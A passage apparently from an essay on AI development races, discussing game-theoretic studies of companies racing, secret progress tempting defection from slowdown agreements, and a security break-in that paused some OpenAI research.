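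Gan also assumes that safety research continues during a pause in capability work. But after the break-in, OpenAI stopped many research tasks that ran code or used the internet until it could secure them. It said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which suggests that the stoppage had delayed some of that work too.

Players could see exactly how far ahead their opponent was, while companies have to rely on releases and rumors. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that this uncertainty makes a race safer. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that can agree to slow down, and finds that the longer a company can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to break the agreement, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Both results can hold because the teams in Armstrong and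 colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and have no agreement to break.

The players were also individuals competing for a few pounds against one opponent, without a board, a regulator or employees who might resign. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players were AI models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did.
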